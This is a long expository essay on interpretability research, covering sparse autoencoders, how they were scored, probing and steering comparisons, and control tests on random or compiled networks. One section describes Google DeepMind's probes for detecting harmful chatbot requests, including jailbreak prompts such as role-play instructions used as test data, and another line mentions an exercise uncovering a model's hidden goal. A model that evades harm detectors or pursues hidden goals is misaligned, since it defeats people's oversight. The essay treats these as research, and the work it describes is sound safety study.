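Anthropic's researchers tried another method before this one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe training language models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case only one. This rules out superposition, but many neurons still responded to unrelated things. To explain why, they consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A is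 present, but otherwise must split its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach was not viable and dropped it. Their argument does not count against Gao's later models, which mainly restrict a network's connections rather than its activity.

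### How a sparse autoencoder works

If networks overlap many features on few neurons, each list of activations should be a sum of a few feature directions, and the task is to find those directions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse kind has to do so using only a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry is a direction among the neurons. It takes a list of activations x and works in two steps:

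1. The encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). W, b and c are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its activation fᵢ and adds everything up to get the reconstruction: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

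The first term is the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes any activity in the dictionary, with a weight λ that the researcher sets.

In an invented example with two neurons, three entries have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The first two entries together reproduce the activations exactly at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, and the third does so alone at a strength of 2. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single entry, so training favours the single entry. Training also favours making that entry slightly too weak, because at a strength of 1.95 the reconstruction is slightly off but the total loss falls to 0.1975.

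Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) removed this side effect in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the sparsity term and keeping only the k most active entries on each input. They trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues had trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons.

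Someone has to guess what each of the autoencoder's entries stands for by looking at the text that activates it. One entry in the Anthropic study seemed to stand for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in that script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched it closely, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages other than English. This is good evidence that an autoencoder can find something that studying neurons one at a time would miss. It is weak evidence about the typical entry, because the researchers acknowledged that they had picked examples that were easy to analyse.

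### What the scores measured

Bricken and colleagues looked for a number that could be used to judge a whole dictionary, but reported that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory", so they used other measurements and looked at entries by hand. Over the next two years, researchers mostly compared autoencoders on four scores.

Reconstruction error, the first term of the loss, is often divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. Errors of the same size count equally, although a small error in one direction may change what the model writes and a large one in another may not.

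The average number of active entries per input is called L0. A low L0 keeps explanations short, but it doesn't show whether the entries mean anything. Since allowing more active entries reduces the error, researchers usually plotted the two scores against each other and counted a lower error at the same L0 as progress. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this measure fails in the extreme case. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible list of activations would reconstruct each list perfectly with one active entry, without explaining any of them.

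Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when it has to work from the reconstruction. The testers run the model normally, then with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, and then with zeros in their place:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model) × 100%

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. In an invented example, the model's normal loss is 2, its loss with the reconstruction is 2.4, and its loss with zeros is 10, so the autoencoder scores (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2), or 95%. Even with that score, the 0.4 rise in loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. As in causal scrubbing, an easy baseline inflates the percentage, here because zeros do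 so much damage. If the baseline had used average activations instead and its loss had been 4, the same autoencoder would have scored only 80%.

Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. Even a perfect explanation of the reconstruction would explain only that weaker model. Gao and colleagues recommended reporting the equivalent computation instead of the percentage. Researchers still use the percentage, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it with zeros as the baseline. The percentage also can't be compared across studies, because their baselines differ. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79%, but their baseline set only one layer's contribution to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues' baseline removed everything the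 model had computed up to that point.

The fourth score, rated interpretability, came closest to what researchers wanted. In the Anthropic study, an annotator used a rubric to rate dictionary entries and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median dictionary entry scored 12, meaning the annotator had a confident and consistent hypothesis. No one can rate millions of entries by hand, so researchers used language models instead. A model writes a description of an entry from examples, then uses the description to predict where else the entry will be active.

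A description can pass this test and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score because it covers every case in which the unit is active, and the test seldom checks cases in which the unit is inactive. A dictionary could also get an excellent average rating if it had thousands of tidy entries that are hardly ever active and a few hundred meaningless ones that account for nearly all the activity. No rating of this kind can show that the entries reflect something the network learned. Showing that requires a control test on a network with random weights.

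### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a different kind of test. They had put much of their effort into autoencoders but could not tell how well the method worked, since nobody knows a language model's true features. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, the method should already help with some task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They tested whether it helped detect harmful requests to a chatbot.

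The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. The team compared it with sparse probes, which use only one or a few dictionary entries. They expected the linear probe to do better on prompts like those in its training data, but sparse probes to generalise better to unfamiliar ones. A classifier with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, which should be harder for one that depends on a few meaningful concepts.

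The team worked with Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's openly available models. The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to stop a model from refusing, such as an instruction to play a character. Some of the harmless requests looked harmful but only asked the model to count the words in a nasty sentence. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources, and they used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that weren't in the probes' training data.

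The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single entry could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. The team then suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat text, but training them further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

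They also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar ones, it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original autoencoder, so the probe ranked roughly one pair in twenty wrongly instead of one in a thousand. These probes were not sparse, so sparsity in the probe can't explain the loss, and the autoencoder must have discarded information that mattered for recognising harm.

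This is better evidence than most of what the field had produced. The team made a prediction that could fail, on a task where it thought its own method had an advantage, and published the failure. The test also had weaknesses. The linear probe scored 0.999, so autoencoders could at best tie it. The team had also used dictionary entries to clean the data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have relied on the same accidental difference and done worse.

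Smith and colleagues also became less sure that a perfect dictionary should have beaten probes. "Harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case no small set of entries would capture it. A reader of their post suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the testers'. An autoencoder that correctly recovered the model's concept would then still lose to a probe trained on the testers' labels.

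The team called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and gave more weight to the evidence as a whole. Other groups had found that simpler methods beat autoencoders at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them, and most of the autoencoders' successes came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team therefore stopped prioritizing fundamental research on autoencoders and said that the field had probably invested too much in them. It kept them as a tool and did not give up the idea that models contain concepts worth finding. The decision was an early part of a wider change in the team's strategy.

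### Harder conditions and better baselines

One task could be unrepresentative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried 113, from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They expected autoencoders to lose when there was plenty of clean data, so they looked for conditions in which a good set of concepts ought to help:

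- very few training examples, down to two
- very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test examples that differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language

They also avoided the common practice of trying many versions of a new method and reporting the one that did best on the test, which makes the method look better than it is. They imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard kinds of classifier does best on a separate validation set, and checked whether adding sparse probes to the choices improved the final results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. Adding sparse probes didn't improve average results with scarce or unbalanced data either. A validation set would be misleading when labels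 are wrong or the test data has shifted, so for those cases they compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The sparse probe again had no advantage.

A label can describe a dictionary entry too broadly. One entry, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at picking out English sentences that contained the phrase. On French translations of the same sentences, it scored 0.64. The entry was most active on the English words and not active at all on the French ones.

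An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. Their own probes had used only the last token of each prompt, while Anthropic's used each entry's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. When they switched their autoencoder probes to Anthropic's method, the share of datasets on which autoencoders beat linear probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the linear probes still used only the last token. When the researchers compared the autoencoders with a linear probe that could also use the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

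Much the same happened when the researchers used dictionary entries to find flaws in datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, the entry that best told them apart responded mostly to full stops. The AI texts tended to end with one and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. The autoencoder's apparent advantage disappeared when the researchers ran an ordinary probe over a large body of text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, both methods exposed wrong labels, but the autoencoder kept some advantage because a single entry did better than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences.

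These results make DeepMind's harder to dismiss, but the two studies are not independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both studies mainly used the same family of autoencoders, released by DeepMind. A flaw in that family could have produced both failures. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this worry by repeating their core experiments with another company's model and another group's autoencoders. They also acknowledged that probing is a proxy, and that even the true features might make only slightly better probes.

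### Whether better scores meant better tools

By then researchers had proposed a series of improved autoencoders, which they justified mostly by lower error at the same L0. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One was how well one can use the dictionary to change a single fact without changing related ones, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Gains in error and L0 did not reliably bring gains on the other measures. The Matryoshka autoencoder did slightly worse on error and L0 but much better at keeping separate concepts apart, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically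 significant.

Rated interpretability was a slightly better guide. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared each autoencoder's usual automated interpretability rating with its score for steering. Steering means adding an entry's direction to the activations while the model writes, to push a concept such as "cake" into the text. For the steering score, a judge model rated whether the concept appeared, whether the answer still followed the user's instruction, and whether it read fluently.

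The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30. This means that if you pick two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared among those with hundreds of active entries. To test whether entries that steer badly were obscuring a closer relationship, the researchers selected the entries that most changed the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering by about half over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation fell to roughly zero. Being easy to describe and being useful for control thus seem to be largely separate properties, at least when judge models do the scoring.

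The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, hoping that they would turn any activation into something people could read. In late 2025 it judged that in the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity" it had learned little about whether they could. It had shown that the method worked on large models and had found designs with better scores, but nobody expected the error to reach zero, and nobody could say what a smaller error would make possible. The team thought it would have moved much faster if it had measured its progress on practical tasks, and that it had learned far more from the failed prediction about sparse probes.

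This resembles the decline that Lakatos warned about, in which researchers solve problems of their own making and lose sight of the original question. Researchers made progress on real problems: entries that never became active, strengths that came out too low, and dictionaries that reconstructed poorly. But these were problems with autoencoders, and solving them did not show whether autoencoders explained language models. Researchers could also improve the scores without testing the framework. A new design could fail to lower the error, but no value of the error would have counted against the idea that models are made of features.

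### Two conclusions from one defeat

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of DeepMind's results that when a simple baseline beats an autoencoder, this is evidence against both the method and the field as a whole. It suggests that the autoencoder's earlier success on the task was less impressive than it looked, and that people need interpretability for fewer tasks than they had thought.

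The weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. Marks argued that a linear probe is not an interpretability method when people use it only as a classifier, because nobody looks at what its direction means. The probe's better results on harmful requests should therefore mostly lower one's opinion of interpretability in general. When researchers do examine what a linear probe responds to, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with the full stops, they are interpreting it. If the probe then does better than autoencoders, one interpretability method has outperformed another, which should lower one's opinion of the field only slightly.

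Marks also thought DeepMind had tested the wrong claim. Its experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. That could be false even if autoencoders decomposed activations perfectly. Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method meant to be useful in practice ought to help with it. He also took such a large gap as a sign that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

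Marks seems right about the sparse probes, but the results from probes on the reconstruction support Nanda. Those probes could use everything the autoencoder had kept, with no limit on the number of concepts, and they still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The method is therefore responsible for at least that part of the failure. The ordinary probe's near-perfect score should worry the rest of the field, since a better dictionary could hardly have improved on it. Someone who had worked on the DeepMind experiments said in the same discussion that they had lowered their expectations of interpretability more broadly and mostly moved to other work.

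This reflected a disagreement about what autoencoders were for. Marks had come to see that many people valued them as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, which could then serve as a basis for safety. Marks agreed that those people needed to revise their views substantially. Marks had never expected that much, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and partial version should already be useful. One of the DeepMind researchers now saw autoencoders as similar to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that may or may not correspond to anything real.

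### Finding what nobody was looking for

The main defence of autoencoders is that, like clustering, they are useful when people don't know what is in their data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that the failures all came from tasks in which someone names a concept in advance and asks the method to detect, add or remove it. Anyone who can name a concept can also collect examples of it and train a probe, or ask the model. The successes came from tasks in which the aim is to find out what the concept is. For example, researchers who traced how a model writes rhyming couplets found "rabbit" active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the line that would end with that word.

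Their main example uses an autoencoder to learn about text rather than about a model. The researchers trained it on numerical representations of a large set of news headlines whose engagement had been recorded. They selected the autoencoder's entries that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than older methods of text analysis or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

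A flawed dictionary can still work here because, once an entry has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept themselves and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder. Even if the entry missed half of the relevant headlines, the test will still show whether the hypothesis was right. By contrast, a flawed entry in a detector for harmful requests keeps making mistakes for as long as the detector is in use.

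Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the results were in, and the main study was their own, which weakens this defence. The defence narrows the claim for autoencoders to the area where other methods had not yet outperformed them. Lakatos would have allowed that, provided the narrower claim went on to predict something new.

There is some evidence that autoencoders can reveal things nobody was looking for. Researchers have since used them to compare two versions of a language model without deciding beforehand what to compare, and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Others applied them to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers. In its late-2025 review, DeepMind's team largely agreed with Peng and colleagues. It called autoencoders a powerful means of discovery,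 but thought that researchers who know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

The other half of the distinction, that autoencoders are weak on known concepts, may be too pessimistic. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering. It also suggests that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train language models to follow prompts. Still, it grants that practitioners have good reason to care about the comparison. Peng and colleagues themselves mention favourable results on known concepts, especially where cost matters.

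However, autoencoders have not always beaten the baselines for discovery. Ordinary probes found the same flaws in datasets. Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden goal. One advantage of a dictionary over a probe is that it can show several patterns in the data at once, while a probe shows only the strongest. The DeepMind researcher who had compared autoencoders to clustering thought it still unclear whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need less setup or no access to a model's activations. Autoencoders did suggest better hypotheses in the comparison on headlines, but the people who ran it had also designed the autoencoder method.

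## Control tests on random networks and on systems already understood

A score for an autoencoder or a circuit means little unless researchers know how the same method would score when there is nothing to find. In a control test, they apply the method to a system that cannot contain what they are looking for, or to one whose workings they already know. The best-known example comes from brain imaging.

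### The dead salmon

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports an experiment in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner divides a brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each. For every voxel, the researchers tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rests in between. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce it less than once in 1,000 tests. By that standard, the salmon had a cluster of active voxels in its brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

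The number of tests explains the false positives. A researcher who runs 10,000 independent tests at a threshold of 5%, where there is nothing to find, should expect 500 positive results. At a threshold of 0.1%, there would still be about 10, and a typical brain scan, with one test for each of its 130,000 voxels, would give about 130. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like real findings.

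The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.0005%, and the chance of any false positive is then about 5%. Other corrections are less strict and miss fewer real effects. Bennett and colleagues tried two of these and found no active voxels, even after relaxing the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. All the major software packages included such corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* did not use one.

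### Explanations of untrained networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In their own demonstration, they randomised all the weights of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance.

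Their survey lists similar results for saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction. It also covers other kinds of failure, such as explanations that change when the input changes slightly, and reasons a language model gives for an answer it reached some other way. These failures may be just as serious, but tests on random networks would not reveal them.

The survey's results on saliency maps go back to Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision about an image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests:

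- **Random weights.** They randomised a trained network one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after.
- **Random labels.** They trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

Gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed substantially in both tests, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided GradCAM builds on it. These two methods produced almost the same maps however many layers were random, so they couldn't help anyone find a fault in a network. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

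Two other methods, which roughly multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape shows up even if the network is random. But someone who looked only at the shapes would have missed that the signs of the remaining values, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the label, lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

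In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several randomised versions. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so the model had no consistent way to recognise it. They used a language model to rate the interpretability of 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder.

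In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. In the control with inconsistent tokens, the scores were close to chance.

The entries themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, because the typical entry responded to only one or a few tokens. An entry that is active only on the word "cat" is easy to describe and scores well, but it gives researchers no information about what the model learned.

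### Random directions in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These critics had themselves proposed an autoencoder design the year before. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for rated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at recognising a concept from a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact without changing related ones.

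The closest matches mostly came from the mildest baseline, so these figures are less damaging than they look. In that baseline, each dictionary direction started at random and could move during training as long as its similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This leaves a lot of room to learn, because a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in the main model used, where each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

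Directions that stayed completely fixed usually did worse. In one comparison, an autoencoder with fixed directions accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations, instead of 85%. Fixed directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74 for trained autoencoders. But on recognising a concept from a single entry, fixed random directions could score 0.70, the same as trained ones, where guessing scores 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues' explanation is much like the one for the salmon result. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A high score on this test is therefore little evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. They present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment on autoencoders.

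### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction, like causal scrubbing, tests whether a network is running a proposed algorithm. The algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as which of two names a sentence repeats, and the researcher looks for a part of the network's activations that plays this role. Since the variable may be spread over many neurons, the researcher first trains a map that transforms the activations so that one group of numbers holds the variable. The researcher then replaces those numbers with their values from another sentence and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

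Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, any network that does a task can be mapped to any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. They then trained maps on the indirect-object task. With a flexible enough map, random Pythia models of every size tested gave the predicted output in 100% of the tests, including sizes too small to learn the task even with full training. In the largest model, the score was nearly perfect throughout training, though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

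A map this flexible can perform most of the computation itself, so the score is little evidence about the network. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, as they should in a good test. But using linear maps assumes that networks represent features as directions, so a good score for one algorithm cannot fully justify that assumption.

### What a random network still contains

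If a method finds something in a random network, what it finds in a trained one may still be real. Unlike the dead salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, a random network's activations contain a lot of information about its input.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the activations are a sum of a few feature directions:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

If the next layer multiplies them by a table of random weights W, the result is

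Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

This is a sum of the same features at the same strengths, in new directions. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random networks with these steps seemed to preserve this kind of structure and sometimes strengthen it. An autoencoder that finds an entry for Arabic script in a random network may therefore be correct, because the text really was in Arabic script. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this entry, although it did remove the salmon's brain activity.

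Heap and colleagues' control with inconsistent tokens is the closest equivalent of the salmon. The scores fell to about chance in that control, so the autoencoder method passed.

Random networks are still a necessary comparison, because they show how much of a result is due to training. Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then counts the number k of copies that score at least as well as the trained network:

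p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If five do, p is 6/101, or about 0.06, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold if none matches.

They tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random copies |
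|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | Better at every layer of BERT | Not significantly better at any layer |
| Parts of speech | Best in the middle layers | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Where a named place is on the map | Much better, even before the first layer | Significantly better by the final layers |

In the geography test, the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers seem to compute something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

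The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because a trained network may use information from its input without adding to it. Méloux and colleagues point out that the BERT layers that failed the test still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the tokens. Researchers need to intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses this information. A random network is of little help here because it performs no task that an ablation could disrupt.

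Some methods do show a large difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. They suggest that in language, unlike chess, meaningful concepts are already rare and separate in the input, which would make a random language model unusually easy to describe.

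### Systems whose workings are known

A method that correctly finds no structure in noise may still miss real structure. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests for this by applying the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An earlier project had mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip running three video games, which stood in for an animal's behaviour.

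In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated processor running three video games, much as interpretability researchers ablate neurons. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered to only one or two of the games. A neuroscientist might call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it would be part of a general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers.

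An analysis of the wiring was more successful, identifying the transistors that store values and some that control the registers. But it also sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Neither method revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and calculating that computer science students learn.

Removing the "Donkey Kong transistor" stops the game every time, and more data would not change that, so the finding is not a false positive like the salmon's brain activity. The mistake is to conclude that because the game needs the transistor, the transistor's purpose is to run that game. Researchers can make the same mistake with an attention head that they have tested on only one kind of sentence.

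Interpretability researchers have some advantages over Jonas and Kording, who thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. People who study language models can write prompts that come closer to this, and they can swap activations between inputs as well as remove them. This is another argument for narrow tasks like the indirect-object one.

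Interpretability researchers have also built systems whose workings are known. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at familiar shapes. Results on networks with known algorithms have been mixed. Built-in circuits passed Shi and colleagues' strict tests, but Miller and colleagues' two ablations gave conflicting results about a connection.

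Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, attempted full reverse engineering. They generated many programs, compiled them into transformers, and trained another network to recover each program from the transformer's weights. That network reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly. Over 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals, so roughly 40% were different programs with the same behaviour.

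The decompiler's result is impressive, but compiled weights are much simpler than trained ones, and the decompiler was trained on many examples made by the same compiler. The Tracr paper also says that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. A method that works on compiled networks may therefore still fail on trained ones, though failure on a compiled network is strong evidence against a method.

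Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar control for autoencoders, using synthetic activations. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, the design from Gao and colleagues that keeps the k most active entries, recovered 43%.

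When all the features were equally common, Gao and colleagues' design recovered 99.9% of them. Another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still accounted for about 67% of the variation. The data fitted the framework's assumptions perfectly, with a few features active at a time and a fixed direction for each. The failures are therefore evidence against the designs and against using reconstruction as a score, but they don't show whether real networks meet those assumptions.

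### Bad statistics and a bad framework

Brain imaging researchers responded to their field's problem by correcting their statistics. In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett described the modest aim of getting the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected results to use basic corrections. By 2012, when the study won an Ig Nobel Prize, the share of studies without a correction had reportedly fallen to about 10%. It is hard to know how much of this decline was due to the salmon study.

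Researchers kept the framework of linking mental functions to activity in parts of the brain. This was reasonable, because the salmon study had exposed an error in the analysis and had not tested the framework itself. But the correction did not solve everything. Méloux and colleagues note that one brain region can serve several functions, so activity there does not show which function a person is using.

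Méloux and colleagues think adding the missing correction would not fully solve interpretability's problem, because several explanations often fit the evidence equally well, as they did for the XOR network. They give the example of a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both is perfectly faithful. Testing more inputs won't show which circuit is the right explanation. Choosing the smallest won't either, because the circuits with only A and only B are the same size.

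A different experiment can tell the circuits apart. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest average error over the questions q:

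L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. They should also report how uncertain the estimate is and test it against alternatives such as a random network.

One objection is that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one method at a time. This is a good answer for false positives, but less convincing for the microprocessor. Their procedure could show that a "Donkey Kong transistor" also matters to a fourth game only if someone had included that game among the questions, and it would not give anyone the idea of a register. They accept that researchers must choose the questions to suit their purpose, and that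 the procedure is not meant for exploratory work.

One possible way to tell bad statistics from a bad framework is to correct the analysis or add a proper control. Findings that depend on bad statistics should then disappear, while findings from a bad framework may survive every correction and still not explain how the system works. Most of the random-network results fall between these cases, because the patterns are real but researchers have often taken them as evidence of something the network learned.

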